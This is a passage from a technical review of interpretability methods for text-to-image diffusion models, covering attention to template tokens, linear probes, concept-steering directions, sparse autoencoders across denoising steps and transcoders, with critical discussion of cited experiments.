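With long prompts, the words together receive more attention than the template, but each template token still receives several times as much as each word. In Qwen-Image, this per-token ratio grew from 5.3 at t = 1 to 7.7 near t = 0. FLUX.2 keeps 33 template tokens, which helps explain the high total attention its template receives.

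Li and colleagues then tested what the template tokens contribute, first by replacing them before they entered the diffusion transformer. Giving one prompt the template tokens of another left the object unchanged. Using a single average template for 40 new prompts gave images with a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals, although a few lost the object or showed a different number of objects. The template tokens therefore carry little information about the prompt when they leave the text encoder.

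Li and colleagues next intervened inside the network. To keep the experiments simple, they used a version of Qwen-Image-2512 distilled to two steps and ran only one step. They generated "An apple" and "A banana", then copied queries, keys and values from the banana run into the apple run, one attention head at a time, across the network's 1,440 heads. When they started with the heads that attended most to the prompt words, the image did not become a banana. It drifted towards a portrait of a person, which is what the model draws from an empty prompt. When they started with the heads that attended least to the words, the apple became a banana after they had copied about 18% of the heads.

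They also restricted the template tokens' attention. The apple still appeared when these tokens could not attend to the prompt words, but it disappeared when they could not attend to the image tokens, once the restriction covered the first two layers. Li and colleagues conclude that the prompt's meaning enters the image tokens in the first block, passes to the template tokens in the second, and remains available there to the image tokens in deeper blocks. They call the template tokens "implicit semantic registers" that maintain the object's identity.

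The evidence for that last claim is mixed. The copied heads included the queries, keys and values of the image tokens, so the banana could have come from the image tokens. When Li and colleagues copied only the template tokens, the image changed drastically after a fraction of the blocks, but no banana appeared even when they copied them in every block. They accept that the image tokens and prompt words carry part of the object's identity. The drastic change shows that the image depends on the template tokens, but one might expect a register that held "banana" to push the picture towards a banana.

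A useful control would copy template tokens from a second apple run with different starting noise. If that also destroyed the apple, the cause would be a mismatch between the two runs rather than a change of identity. Blocking attention from the template tokens to the image has a similar problem, because it removes most of their normal input and may leave them in a state that never occurred in training.

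A pruning experiment by Li and colleagues is another reason for caution. They removed 288 heads from the last 80% of the steps and measured the GenEval score, which was 76.1 for the full model.

| Heads removed | GenEval |
|---|---|
| Those attending most to prompt words | 75.5 |
| Those attending most to template tokens | 69.6 |
| Random | 51.3 |

Silencing the heads that attend to the template has a larger effect than silencing those that attend to the prompt words, but silencing a random set has a far larger effect than either. Random sets include heads that connect image tokens to one another, and silencing even a small fraction of those breaks the image into incoherent patches. The experiment silenced heads only after the first 20% of steps, so the heads that attend to the prompt words may still be needed in those early steps.

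### What this means for maps of prompt words

A map built from prompt words shows only one of the ways text can affect the image. Suppose an image token gives 0.04 of its attention to "fox", 0.01 to "sofa", 0.19 to the template and 0.76 to other image tokens. A map that compares only the two words assigns this token 80% to "fox" and omits the template, which received almost four times as much attention as both words together. If the template tokens carry information about the fox at that point, the map does not show it. A faint map for "fox" in a deep block is therefore poor evidence that the model no longer represents the fox.

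FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 have no chat template, so the result does not directly apply to them. ConceptAttention is also less affected by the problem because it compares the contents of tokens, not how strongly image tokens attend to each word. It can therefore locate the fox regardless of how the information reached the image, but it cannot identify the route.

To test whether the word "fox" matters at t = 0.9, a researcher could block the image tokens from reading it at that step alone, finish the run, and check for a fox. Blocking another word that receives equal attention would show how much of the change comes from the blocking itself. In Qwen-Image, the test would also have to block the template tokens, both separately and together with the word. If the fox still appeared after each separate block but not after the combined one, either the word or the template tokens would be enough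 to produce it, and blocking only the word would have made the word look irrelevant.

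## Probes trained on intermediate activations

A probe is a small model that learns to predict a label from another network's activations while that network stays frozen. The label can be anything a person or program can assign, such as whether a picture contains a fox. The simplest probe is linear. For an activation h it computes

P(fox) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts only the weights w and the number b. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activation contains information about the fox that a weighted sum can recover.

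Training probes at many layers and steps shows where a concept is readable. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) did this for FLUX.1 [dev] in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*. They generated images from prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book" and recorded each object word's key vector in all 1,368 attention heads. They labeled each vector by whether the object appeared in the finished image. Probes in the first layers did little better than chance. In the middle layers the best head reached 91.0%, and the top 300 heads all exceeded 80%. The early probes may do badly because the text vectors have taken in little image information by then.

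Probe accuracy peaked at intermediate steps, but accuracy at early steps is hard to interpret because the labels describe the finished image. When Baek and colleagues applied the same labelling to decoded clean predictions, early predictions agreed with the final label only 41% of the time, compared with 97% at intermediate steps. If a car appears only later in denoising, a probe could correctly detect its absence at an early step and still be scored as wrong.

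### Available information and used information

A probe's high accuracy does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Suppose one number in an activation is 1 when the image contains a fox and 0 otherwise, but every later layer multiplies that number by zero. A probe can use the number to detect the fox perfectly, yet changing it has no effect on the image.

An intervention can test whether the model uses the information a probe detects. For each of the 300 most accurate heads, Baek and colleagues subtracted the average key when an object was present from the average key when it was missing, then added a multiple of the difference to the key for the object's word during the first 15 of 30 steps. They reasoned that a stronger signal of absence would prompt the model to draw the object. In 100 cases where FLUX.1 [dev] had left out an object, shifting the key for that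 object's word made the object appear 70% of the time. Shifting the keys for objects already present instead made the missing object appear 14% of the time.

The table gives the accuracy for prompts with two and six objects.

| Change to the keys | Two objects | Six objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Towards "missing", 300 most accurate heads | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Towards "present", same heads | 0.72 | 0.02 |
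| Random direction, same heads | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Towards "missing", 300 least accurate heads | 0.81 | 0.15 |

The last row supports the probes, since intervening in heads where they failed did not help. But with six objects, a random direction produced more than half of the improvement, which means much of the gain does not depend on the direction that separates missing from present objects.

### Layers and architectures in Revelio

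In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram tested how well a classifier could identify cat and dog breeds from the activations of the original DiT and three U-Nets. One of the U-Nets, DeepFloyd-IF, works on pixels instead of latents. They added noise to real photographs, rather than generating images, and ran each model on the noisy photographs with an empty prompt.

| Model | Part of the network | Accuracy at noise level 25 | Accuracy at noise level 200 |
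|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Bottleneck | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Decoder block | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| SD 2.1 | Bottleneck | 56.8% | 56.2% |
| SD 2.1 | Decoder block | 84.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | Bottleneck | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| DeepFloyd-IF | Decoder block | 84.1% | 76.1% |
| DiT | Block 10 | 87.5% | 80.9% |
| DiT | Block 14 | 88.6% | 83.0% |

The noise levels run from 0 to 1,000. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, levels 25 and 200 correspond to t ≈ 0.13 and 0.36, so the table covers late steps, when most of the picture is already visible. The best DiT block matched the best U-Net block. The DiT block lost more accuracy at level 200, but the DiT uses a different noise schedule, so the two models don't have the same amount of noise at a given level.

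The best layer also depends on the label. On Caltech-101, a set of broad categories such as elephants and sailing ships, the U-Net bottleneck came much closer to the decoder block. Kim and colleagues suggest that coarse shape is enough for those categories, while telling breeds apart takes finer detail. (They also trained sparse autoencoders, which look for features without labels.)

The classifier is a convolutional network with a reported 40 million parameters. A network that large can learn to identify the breed from any activation that preserves enough of the photograph. The scores are therefore good evidence that the activations preserve this detail, but weaker evidence that the diffusion model represents breeds as such. Training the same classifier directly on the noisy latents would show how much the diffusion model's processing adds.

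### Why readability peaks at intermediate noise

Several studies have found that probes work better on photographs with a moderate amount of noise than on clean or very noisy ones. *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) derives this peak for artificial data. Each artificial image has a large component in a few directions specific to its class, plus a small component of size δ in the other directions. The small component represents details irrelevant to the class, such as the background.

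They then add noise of standard deviation σ, which corresponds to t = σ/(1 + σ) on the straight path. If the class is clear, the ideal denoiser multiplies the two components by different factors:

- class component: 1/(1 + σ²)
- irrelevant detail: δ²/(δ² + σ²)

With δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.2, the denoiser keeps 96% of the class component and 50% of the detail. At σ = 1, it keeps 50% of the class component and 4% of the detail. More noise weakens the output but increases the class component's share of it.

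Too much noise hides the class as well. The denoiser then spreads its weight over several classes, and its output mixes their directions. For K classes, the ratio of class signal to everything else is approximately

C/(K − 1) · [(1 + (σ²/δ²)·h(w⁺)) / (1 + (σ²/δ²)·h(w⁻))]²

where h(w) = (1 − δ²)w + δ². Here w⁺ is the average weight on the correct class, w⁻ is the average weight on a wrong one, and C is a factor that falls with noise but has little effect on the shape of the curve.

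With three classes and δ = 0.2, the squared bracket grows from 1 without noise to 3.7 at σ = 0.2 and 54 at σ = 0.6, as long as the denoiser puts all its weight on the correct class (w⁺ = 1, w⁻ = 0). It returns to 1 once all three classes have equal weight. The peak lies in between, where noise has removed much of the irrelevant detail but has not yet hidden the class.

In tests with image models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this ratio and the accuracy of linear probes rose and fell together. When Li and colleagues trained U-Nets on so few images that the models began to copy them, the peak faded and accuracy only fell as noise increased. They did not test diffusion transformers, and their data model assumes that the classes occupy directions at right angles to one another.

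The theory concerns real photographs with added noise, where the label is correct at every noise level. It does not explain the peak that Baek and colleagues found during generation, where the requested object may not exist yet at an early step.

### Forecasting the quality of the finished image

Probes can also predict how good an image will be before it is finished, so a user can abandon weak attempts. (Newman and colleagues do something similar with videos of mazes.) Two such probes from 2026 predict ImageReward, a score that estimates how much people would like an image given its prompt. The usual test is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and real scores put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

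The first is Probe-Select, which Guo and colleagues used to get their correlations of 0.99 after 20% of the steps. On the shifted schedule that Stable Diffusion 3 uses at 1024×1024, that point is t ≈ 0.92. For SD3.5 Large, the correlation with ImageReward was 0.29 after 5% of the steps, 0.78 after 10% and 0.92 after 15%.

Guo and colleagues also decoded the clean prediction at the 20% point and scored it with BLIP-ITM, a model that estimates whether an image matches its prompt. The correlation was only about 0.52, compared with 0.98 for the probe trained to predict the same score. The probe had an advantage in this comparison because BLIP-ITM was not trained on unfinished images.

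The probe receives an encoding of the prompt as well as the image activations, so the 0.99 correlation does not measure what the activations alone contain. When Guo and colleagues dropped the part of training that aligns the probe with the prompt, the correlation on FLUX.1 [dev] fell to 0.66. A probe that recognises hard prompts will also score well across images from different prompts, even if it cannot tell which seed is best for a given prompt.

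The forecasts also barely improved between 20% and 60% of the steps. On FLUX.1 [dev], the correlation for the aesthetic score stayed at 0.69, although the finished image completely determines that score. This suggests the probe limits accuracy at that stage more than any lack of information in the run does.

If a user starts N seeds, stops after a fraction η of the steps and finishes only the best K, the cost relative to finishing all of them is

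η + (1 − η)·K/N

Running five seeds to the 20% point and finishing only one takes 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36 of the compute needed to finish all five, or 1.8 times the compute for a single image. On FLUX.1 [dev], the chosen images had an average ImageReward of 1.79, compared with 0.92 for all five. In a separate test with ten seeds, the averages were about 1.36 and 0.95. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, because choosing from ten should work at least as well as choosing from five, and the averages without selection are nearly equal.

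The second probe reads attention maps instead of block outputs. In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) noticed that when an object is missing from the final image, the map for its word was often diffuse early in the run. They trained a convolutional network to predict ImageReward from these early maps. The table gives its rank correlations in 25-step runs.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 |
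|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Accuracy is highest at step 10, but by only 0.01, so it is closer to a plateau than a peak. Cui and colleagues chose test images with a wide range of quality, which tends to produce higher correlations than ordinary output would. The correlations of around 0.5 at step 1, when the latent is still almost pure noise, may largely reflect the difficulty of the prompts.

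Testing selection among ten seeds for the same prompt removes that advantage, and the gains are smaller. Selection at step 5 raised the average ImageReward from 0.71 to 0.82 on SDXL and from 1.02 to 1.06 on FLUX.1 [dev]. It took 42.6 seconds, compared with 147 for finishing all ten images and 14.7 for generating one. The 0.04 gain on FLUX.1 [dev] is modest for a process that takes nearly three times as long as generating a single image.

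### Concept directions from contrasting prompts

Pairs of prompts can provide a concept direction without a trained classifier. A researcher writes pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "a happy person in a park" and "a sad person in a park", and records the activations h⁺ and h⁻ for each pair. The direction is the average difference:

d = mean(h⁺ − h⁻)

Adding α·d to the activations of a new run should then strengthen the concept, with α setting how much.

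A diffusion transformer has thousands of token vectors at every layer and step, so researchers must choose which to average. *CASteer* (2025) computes a separate direction from the cross-attention output for each layer and step, and subtracts it to remove a concept. *SHIFT* (2026) uses the text tokens after each block and keeps a separate difference for each token position. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) sums over selected tokens only, because the 4,096 image tokens are so redundant that the important ones are hard to find.

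A simpler version, tested on PixArt-α, averages the cross-attention output over all image tokens, separately for each layer and denoising step. It uses 35 prompt pairs and 20 denoising steps. It rescales the directions at each step together, so that layers with a larger difference are changed more. During generation, it changes only the prompted pass of classifier-free guidance.

Increasing α made the chosen concept steadily stronger on PixArt-α, and later on PixArt-Σ. In many cases, the images matched the concept at least as well as images from a prompt that named it, according to CLIP scores, but these scores can miss unwanted changes elsewhere in the image. A direction for "surprise" computed only from prompts about people also worked on a cat.

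The method worked best for broad properties such as style and facial expression. Averaging over tokens helps explain this. If adding glasses changes 41 of 4,096 tokens, the average difference is about 1% of the change at those tokens, and the method adds it to every token, including those in the background.

Subtracting a direction was much less reliable than adding it, possibly because the prompt reintroduces the concept at every block. When adding a direction works, later layers must be responding to it, but the model may not rely on the same direction when the concept comes from the prompt.

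## Sparse autoencoders across denoising steps

Probes and contrasting prompts find only concepts that researchers choose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, from unlabelled activations, and researchers name the features afterwards.

Denoising complicates this because the model applies the same layer at every noise level. Following a feature through a run requires knowing that it represents the same thing at each step.

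### Encoder, decoder and loss

In the most common design, an encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(h − b)))

ĥ = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest strengths. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) used 5,120 features for activations of 1,280 numbers and allowed 10 or 20 to be active at once. A dictionary larger than the activation makes sense if the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, with only a few present in any one place.

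Training minimizes

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, e = h − ĥ is what the active features missed, and ê is an attempt to rebuild it from features that have long been inactive. Without this term, many features would never become active at all. An older design, L1, drops TopK and adds a penalty on the sum of the strengths. (Transcoders, a related tool, predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activation.)

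Suppose an activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three features: "fur" = (1, 0), "blue" = (0, 1) and "fabric" = (0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, b is zero, the encoder uses the same three directions, and k = 1. For h = (1.3, 1.5), the strengths are 1.30 for "fur", 1.50 for "blue" and 1.98 for "fabric". TopK keeps only "fabric", and the decoder returns 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.19, 1.58). The squared error is 0.02 and the squared length of h is 3.94, so this one feature accounts for 99.5% of the squared length.

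### How features get their names

Training produces numbered features without names, so researchers often collect the images that most activate a feature and ask a person or a vision-language model what the images have in common. Tinaz and colleagues automated this with image-recognition software that outlines and labels every object in a generated picture. They gave a feature an object's label if its active region overlapped the object's outline with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. Some features had no such meaning and were active only in one corner or along one edge, whatever the picture showed. These may exist only to reduce the reconstruction error.

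*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes features searchable by text instead of giving them written names. For each feature, it takes the image patches from the 64 pictures that activate the feature most, converts them to vectors with SigLIP 2, and averages the vectors. SigLIP 2 places images and text in a shared space, so a text query such as "red dress" can retrieve the feature whose average is closest to it.

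Both methods describe what activates a feature, which may not match how adding the feature's direction changes the image. Training again on the same data may also produce different features.

### Why a dictionary may fail at another noise level

In the example above, suppose the model later represents fabric along (0.96, 0.28) instead of (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (1.92, 0.56) then represents only fabric, but the old dictionary gives it 1.92 for "fur" and 1.60 for "fabric". TopK keeps "fur", so anyone reading the result would conclude that fur had replaced fabric.

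A change in scale is often less harmful, because TopK compares features with one another. Both kinds of change may occur in practice. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) compared activations across 50-step runs of Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD 1.5). The first 10 to 15 steps formed a distinct block, and activations in the longer block that followed differed mainly in scale.

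### Separate dictionaries for early, middle and late steps

Tinaz and colleagues avoided the problem by training separate SAEs for the first, middle and last of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4 (SD 1.4), a U-Net. These SAEs explained 50% to 63% of the variance in the bottleneck. But feature 500 in one SAE has no connection to feature 500 in another, so the researchers matched features across steps by the similarity of their labels.

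They then tested whether the features active at a given step predict where objects will appear. For 5,000 new prompts, they looked up the labels of the most active features at each position, marked the positions whose labels were close in meaning to a noun from the prompt, and compared the marked area with the object's outline in the finished image. At the first step, the bottleneck features gave an average IoU of about 0.26, although the model's prediction of the clean image at that step showed nothing recognisable. The bottleneck lies halfway through the network, so a rough layout was readable before the model had finished its first prediction.

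An IoU of 0.26 is a loose match, and a guess based on where such objects usually appear would also score above zero. Still, we would expect some early information about layout with a deterministic sampler. The score had levelled off by the middle step, partly because the automatic outlines were inaccurate.

To find out whether the layout could still change, the researchers tried to move an object to a chosen quarter of the image. They added the directions of the object's features to the bottleneck's update inside that quarter and subtracted them elsewhere. To change the style, they added one feature's direction everywhere. They intervened during the first 20 steps (down to t ≈ 0.69 on Stable Diffusion's noise schedule), the next 20 (down to t ≈ 0.36) or the last 10.

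| Time of intervention | Object in chosen quarter | Closer to target style | Average rise in style score | Visible change from style edit (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Chance level in the first column is 25%. The layout test covered ten objects, and the style test used three features and 1,000 prompts. A style edit counted as closer if it raised the CLIP score at all. Even an irrelevant change would sometimes do that, so the average rise is more informative. Early style edits rearranged the picture without giving it the style, while late ones changed only minor textures.

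Unequal intervention strengths weaken the layout comparison. Tinaz and colleagues used 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 late. Stronger middle edits might have moved more objects, although the ones they used already distorted the picture. The late edits also had only half as many steps to take effect.

When the researchers tried to move a large book to the top left during the middle steps, the book stayed where it was, but a teacup in the top left turned into a book. By then, the positions of objects seem to have been settled, while their identities could still change, as the prompt-switching results also suggested.

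### One dictionary for the whole run

Three newer methods share a dictionary across steps, so a feature keeps the same index throughout the denoising run. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) trains one dictionary per layer and adjusts its input for the noise level. ReSAE (Yeung and colleagues) describes the whole run at each image position with a single list of feature strengths. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) uses the same dictionary for four blocks of a U-Net and all 50 steps.

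| Method | Model | What stays constant | Active features | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinaz and colleagues | SD 1.4 | Nothing across steps | 10 or 20 of 5,120 per step | 50–63% of variance |
| TIDE | PixArt-α, 28 layers | The dictionary within a layer | 5%, with 73,728 features | Cosine similarity 0.964 |
| ReSAE | SD 1.5, bottleneck | The feature strengths for six sampled steps | 50 of 3,840 on average for all six | 47% of variance |
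| SharedSAE | SDXL, four blocks | The dictionary across blocks and steps | 20 of 10,240 per step | 60% of variance |

The methods cannot be ranked by their reconstruction figures, because the models, layers, measures and numbers of active features all differ. If TIDE's 5% means 5% of the features in its dictionary, about 3,700 features are active at once, which makes reconstruction far easier than with 20 active features.

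#### Adjusting the input for the noise level

TIDE rescales and shifts each activation before encoding it:

h_mod = h · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

This is the modulation that DiT blocks already use, and TIDE starts from the model's own modulation weights. This modulation can correct the size and offset of each number in the activation, but not undo a general rotation like the one in the fabric example.

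TIDE's improvement on PixArt-α was modest. On new images, the mean squared error fell from 0.0126 for an ordinary SAE to 0.0102 for TIDE, and cosine similarity rose from 0.962 to 0.964. Replacing the model's activations with TIDE's reconstructions raised the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of the resulting images from 7.30 to 10.49 in block 4, but only to 7.64 in block 27. Errors in block 4 pass through many more blocks, which may explain the difference. In block 27, an ordinary SAE did better than TIDE, with an FID of 7.34.

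Images that strongly activated the same feature shared properties such as "near", "shadow" or "beak". This shows what some of the features represent, but not at which step a feature first appears.

#### Recording only what changes

Yeung and colleagues start from the observation that much of an activation carries over from the previous step. In SD 1.5, a linear prediction from one sampled step to the next explained 67% of the variance. If a lawn appears at one step and stays, an ordinary dictionary has to represent it again at every later step. ReSAE therefore stores the first activation and, for each later step, only the part that the prediction missed:

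r_i = h_i − (W_i h_(i−1) + b_i)

It joins these pieces into one vector for each image position and trains one SAE on these vectors. The six sampled steps in SD 1.5 correspond to t ≈ 0.93, 0.84, 0.70, 0.54, 0.36 and nearly 0.

The resulting features are much more specific in time. In ReSAE, 64% of features made at least three fifths of their contribution at a single transition between sampled steps, compared with 4% for an SAE trained on the unprocessed activations. One feature appeared over a lawn between the second and third sampled steps and persisted there, and another grew late in the run over a necklace on a display bust. Some of this persistence is built in, because the linear prediction carries a feature's direction forward.

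To test whether the features record when something happened, the researchers switched the prompt in SD 1.5 at one of four steps and trained a classifier to identify the step from the change in feature strengths. They repeated the test on DiT-XL/2 by switching the ImageNet class at one of three steps. The baseline was the SAE trained on unprocessed activations for SD 1.5, and a dictionary conditioned on the noise level, as in TIDE, for DiT-XL/2.

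| Information given to the classifier | SD 1.5, ReSAE | SD 1.5, comparison | DiT-XL/2, ReSAE | DiT-XL/2, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 45% | 31% | 80% | 51% |
| Five most informative features | 40% | 33% | 62% | 54% |
| Only the overall size of the change | 37% | 41% | 85% | 90% |
| All features, with size removed | 54% | 27% | 80% | 54% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 33% | 33% |

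The row for size matters most on the transformer, where the size of the change alone identified the step better than the features did, because earlier switches cause larger changes. With size removed, ReSAE kept its advantage when the classifier used all the features, but the two methods performed equally well with only five. The transformer result therefore supports the claim that the full set of features contains timing information, but it is weaker evidence that a few features are enough to identify when a change occurred.

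On SD 1.5, Yeung and colleagues also used the five features that changed most to identify the time of the switch, without a classifier. They were right in 60% of cases, compared with 25% for the other dictionary. As a control, they used the new prompt from the start, and the method correctly assigned 260 of 290 changes to the first transition. The five features did not indicate the type of edit, and the researchers leave the features' meaning and causal role open.

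Sharing features across steps also makes the switch harder to identify. Separate SAEs for each step, trained on the same residuals, identified it in 63% of cases, compared with 45% for ReSAE. Each of their features belongs to only one step, which makes the task easier but prevents anyone from following a feature from one step to another.

#### Features that replace one another

SharedSAE can be used to compare features across both steps and blocks. It rescales each block's activations, passes them through a small adapter for that block, and adds a correction for the noise level before choosing the 20 active features. Lei and Yao report that it leaves 40.0% of the variance unexplained, while separate SAEs for the four blocks leave 49.2%. The separate SAEs came from a one-step setting, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of sharing.

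The features that best represented a concept changed during denoising, though the concept itself could persist. In the earliest of the four blocks, the overlap between a concept's top five features and its top five at the initial step fell from 0.746 to 0.485, and it fell in the other three blocks too. For trains, benches, horses and airplanes, leading features in the early block weakened while others in a late block strengthened.

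The method complicates this finding in two ways. The correction for the noise level could itself cause some of the turnover, because it raises or lowers features regardless of what is in the picture. The choice of top features also varies with the random seed, with roughly seven of a concept's top ten features staying the same under new seeds.

Suppressing features affects the output. On 142 prompts that tend to produce nudity, a detector found exposed body parts in 59 images without suppression and in 1 with it. When Lei and Yao suppressed "horse", a person with the same outline sometimes replaced the horse. They attribute this to coarse shapes forming early and then persisting.

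### D-Scope: searching for features in one-step transformers

Xu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of SAEs on two diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, each of which can generate an image in a single step. They trained 150 SAEs, covering five layers (2, 8, 14, 20 and 26), three kinds of SAE and five ways of preparing the input. Each SAE had 18,432 features and was trained on 1,152-dimensional activations from 475,000 prompts. In the TopK versions, 64 features were active at a time.

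#### Good reconstruction with few usable features

An SAE can reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still give researchers few features to interpret. In layer 2 of Nitro-1-PixArt, one TopK SAE explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features. A few very large directions can account for most of the variance in a layer, which may explain this result. In every matched pair of SAEs, the one for layer 26 reconstructed its input less accurately than the one for layer 2 but used more of its features.

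Input preparation made a large difference. Starting the bias b at the average activation instead of zero increased the share of features in use in every matched comparison. With TopK and this starting value, the typical share was about 99%.

#### Steering with a single feature

Xu and colleagues test whether steering with one feature can make a local change, such as turning a green dress red. They find a feature with the text query, outline the dress in the original image, and add the feature's direction to the layer-14 activations inside the outline at every denoising step. The prompt and starting noise stay the same.

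A direct search for "red dress" may return a feature for dresses in general. The contrastive version subtracts the text vector for "dress" from the one for "red dress" and searches with the difference. It gave a larger average gain than direct search in all 45 comparisons (15 SAEs in each of three settings). The third setting was SANA, the multi-step teacher model for SANA-Sprint.

The benchmark has 1,000 cases, with 100 target concepts in ten contexts each. The table gives results for one of the best SAEs for steering, an L1 SAE whose bias was initialized to the average activation. Gain is the rise in SigLIP 2 similarity between the edited region and the query, and outside change is the LPIPS distance in the rest of the picture. Both are multiplied by 1,000.

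| Method | SANA-Sprint: gain | Outside change | Nitro-1-PixArt: gain | Outside change | SANA: gain | Outside change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, direct search | 26.2 | 164 | 21.5 | 56 | 23.1 | 224 |
| One feature, contrastive search | 33.4 | 166 | 21.7 | 52 | 30.0 | 242 |
| Dense direction | 38.8 | 147 | 29.0 | 60 | 34.8 | 219 |
| New prompt, same noise | 37.9 | 393 | 36.4 | 290 | 39.3 | 421 |

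The dense direction, a simpler alternative to the SAE, is computed from the region's average activations under the original and target prompts. It produced larger gains than the SAE in all three models and disturbed the rest of the picture less in SANA-Sprint and SANA. The SAE has the advantage that it doesn't require generating the target image first, and researchers can inspect the patches that activate a feature. Rewriting the prompt matched the query well but changed far more of the surroundings.

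These gains are probably too high in absolute terms, because Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths for every case and reported the one with the highest SigLIP 2 score. Even a useless direction would tend to score above zero under this procedure. If its effect on the score varied randomly and independently between strengths, with a standard deviation of 10 on the table's scale, the best of ten would average about 15. Scores at neighbouring strengths are surely related, so the real bias is likely to be smaller, but the benchmark doesn't include a random feature that could be used to measure it. The same selection inflates the dense direction's gains, which brings the ratio between the two methods closer to 1. Xu and colleagues also used SigLIP 2 to choose the features, which favours features that suit its scoring.

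Changes of state or shape, such as opening a closed umbrella, were harder to make with a single direction than changes of colour or pattern.

#### Removing a style

A separate experiment did include a control. For each of ten artistic styles, Xu and colleagues found the feature most specific to it and reversed that feature wherever it was strongly active. With the selected SAEs, a classifier no longer recognised the style in 53.8% of images from SANA-Sprint and 44.0% from Nitro-1-PixArt. When they instead reversed the feature for a different style, the rates were only 3.5% and 1.2%, so the effect depended on which feature they reversed.

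The method almost completely failed on some styles, which the averages don't show. In SANA-Sprint, it removed the mosaic style from all images but removed neon lines from only 2.5%. In Nitro-1-PixArt, it removed neon lines from 90% of images but the Japanese ukiyo-e style from only 2.5%. Another SAE for SANA-Sprint achieved 89% removal on average, but using the feature for the wrong style still achieved 49.5%, which suggests general damage to the image. The best SAE was also chosen using the same images on which its results were reported.

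#### From one step to many

A one-step generator has no sequence of intermediate states, so these SAEs cannot show when a feature appears or disappears. The evidence about multiple steps comes from SANA, where Xu and colleagues reused the SAEs trained on SANA-Sprint. Across the 15 SAEs, contrastive search achieved 82% of the dense direction's gain in SANA and 79% in SANA-Sprint, so the feature directions remained useful over more denoising steps.

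This is less surprising than it looks, because steering uses only the decoder's direction, whereas in the fabric example the encoder fails to detect a concept at another noise level. The experiment also added the direction at every step, so it does not show which steps produced the effect.

Yeung and colleagues tried something similar on SD 1.5, reusing a dictionary from the first step throughout the run. The dictionary still steered the image towards the target prompt. Its gain was smaller than ReSAE's, but the uncertainty intervals overlapped.

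### Which findings extend to transformers

The table lists the models on which these studies tested each finding about time.

| Finding | U-Net | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Features at the first step predict a rough layout | SD 1.4 | – |
| Feature edits move objects early and change style midway | SD 1.4 | – |
| A concept's leading features change during the run | SDXL | – |
| Features record when a prompt or class changed | SD 1.5 | DiT-XL/2 |
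| Adjusting for the noise level improves reconstruction | – | PixArt-α |
| Directions learned at one step can steer a longer run | SD 1.5 | SANA |

Prompt switching on FLUX.1 [dev] and SD3.5 supports a similar order, but it does not show that their features follow the pattern found in SD 1.4. Tinaz and colleagues expect similar concepts to emerge in transformers because they attribute the features mainly to the denoising task. The handover that Lei and Yao found between early and late blocks is harder to extend to transformers, because those blocks sit at different points in the U-Net's downsampling and upsampling path, which a standard DiT does not have.

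A transformer could also provide a cleaner test of the interventions. In a U-Net, skip connections carry information around the bottleneck, and Tinaz and colleagues suspect that this is one reason their early edits had to be so strong. In a DiT, researchers can edit the token vectors after a block, as Xu and colleagues did, and every later block receives the edited version. Repeating the layout and style edits this way, with equal strength at several noise levels, would separate the effect of an edit's timing from the effect of its strength.

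## Tracing how features cause one another

Suppose a prompt asks for a white stop sign and the model draws a red one. An SAE may show that a feature for red is active on the sign. But like a decoded prediction, a list of active features does not show where the red came from. An earlier feature that is active alongside the red one may not be its cause, because a third feature could cause both.

It is hard to trace how one feature influences another because there is usually an MLP between them. A typical SAE feature is a mixture of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the connection between two features through the MLP depends on the input.

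### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, tackled this problem in language models. A transcoder takes an MLP's input x and learns to predict the MLP's output, using a wide layer in which only a few features are active:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimizes the squared error between MLP(x) and TC(x), plus the same penalty on activations as in an L1 SAE. Each feature has an encoder vector e, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the output. If we ignore attention, an earlier feature i contributes this much to a later feature j:

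z_i · (d_i · e_j)

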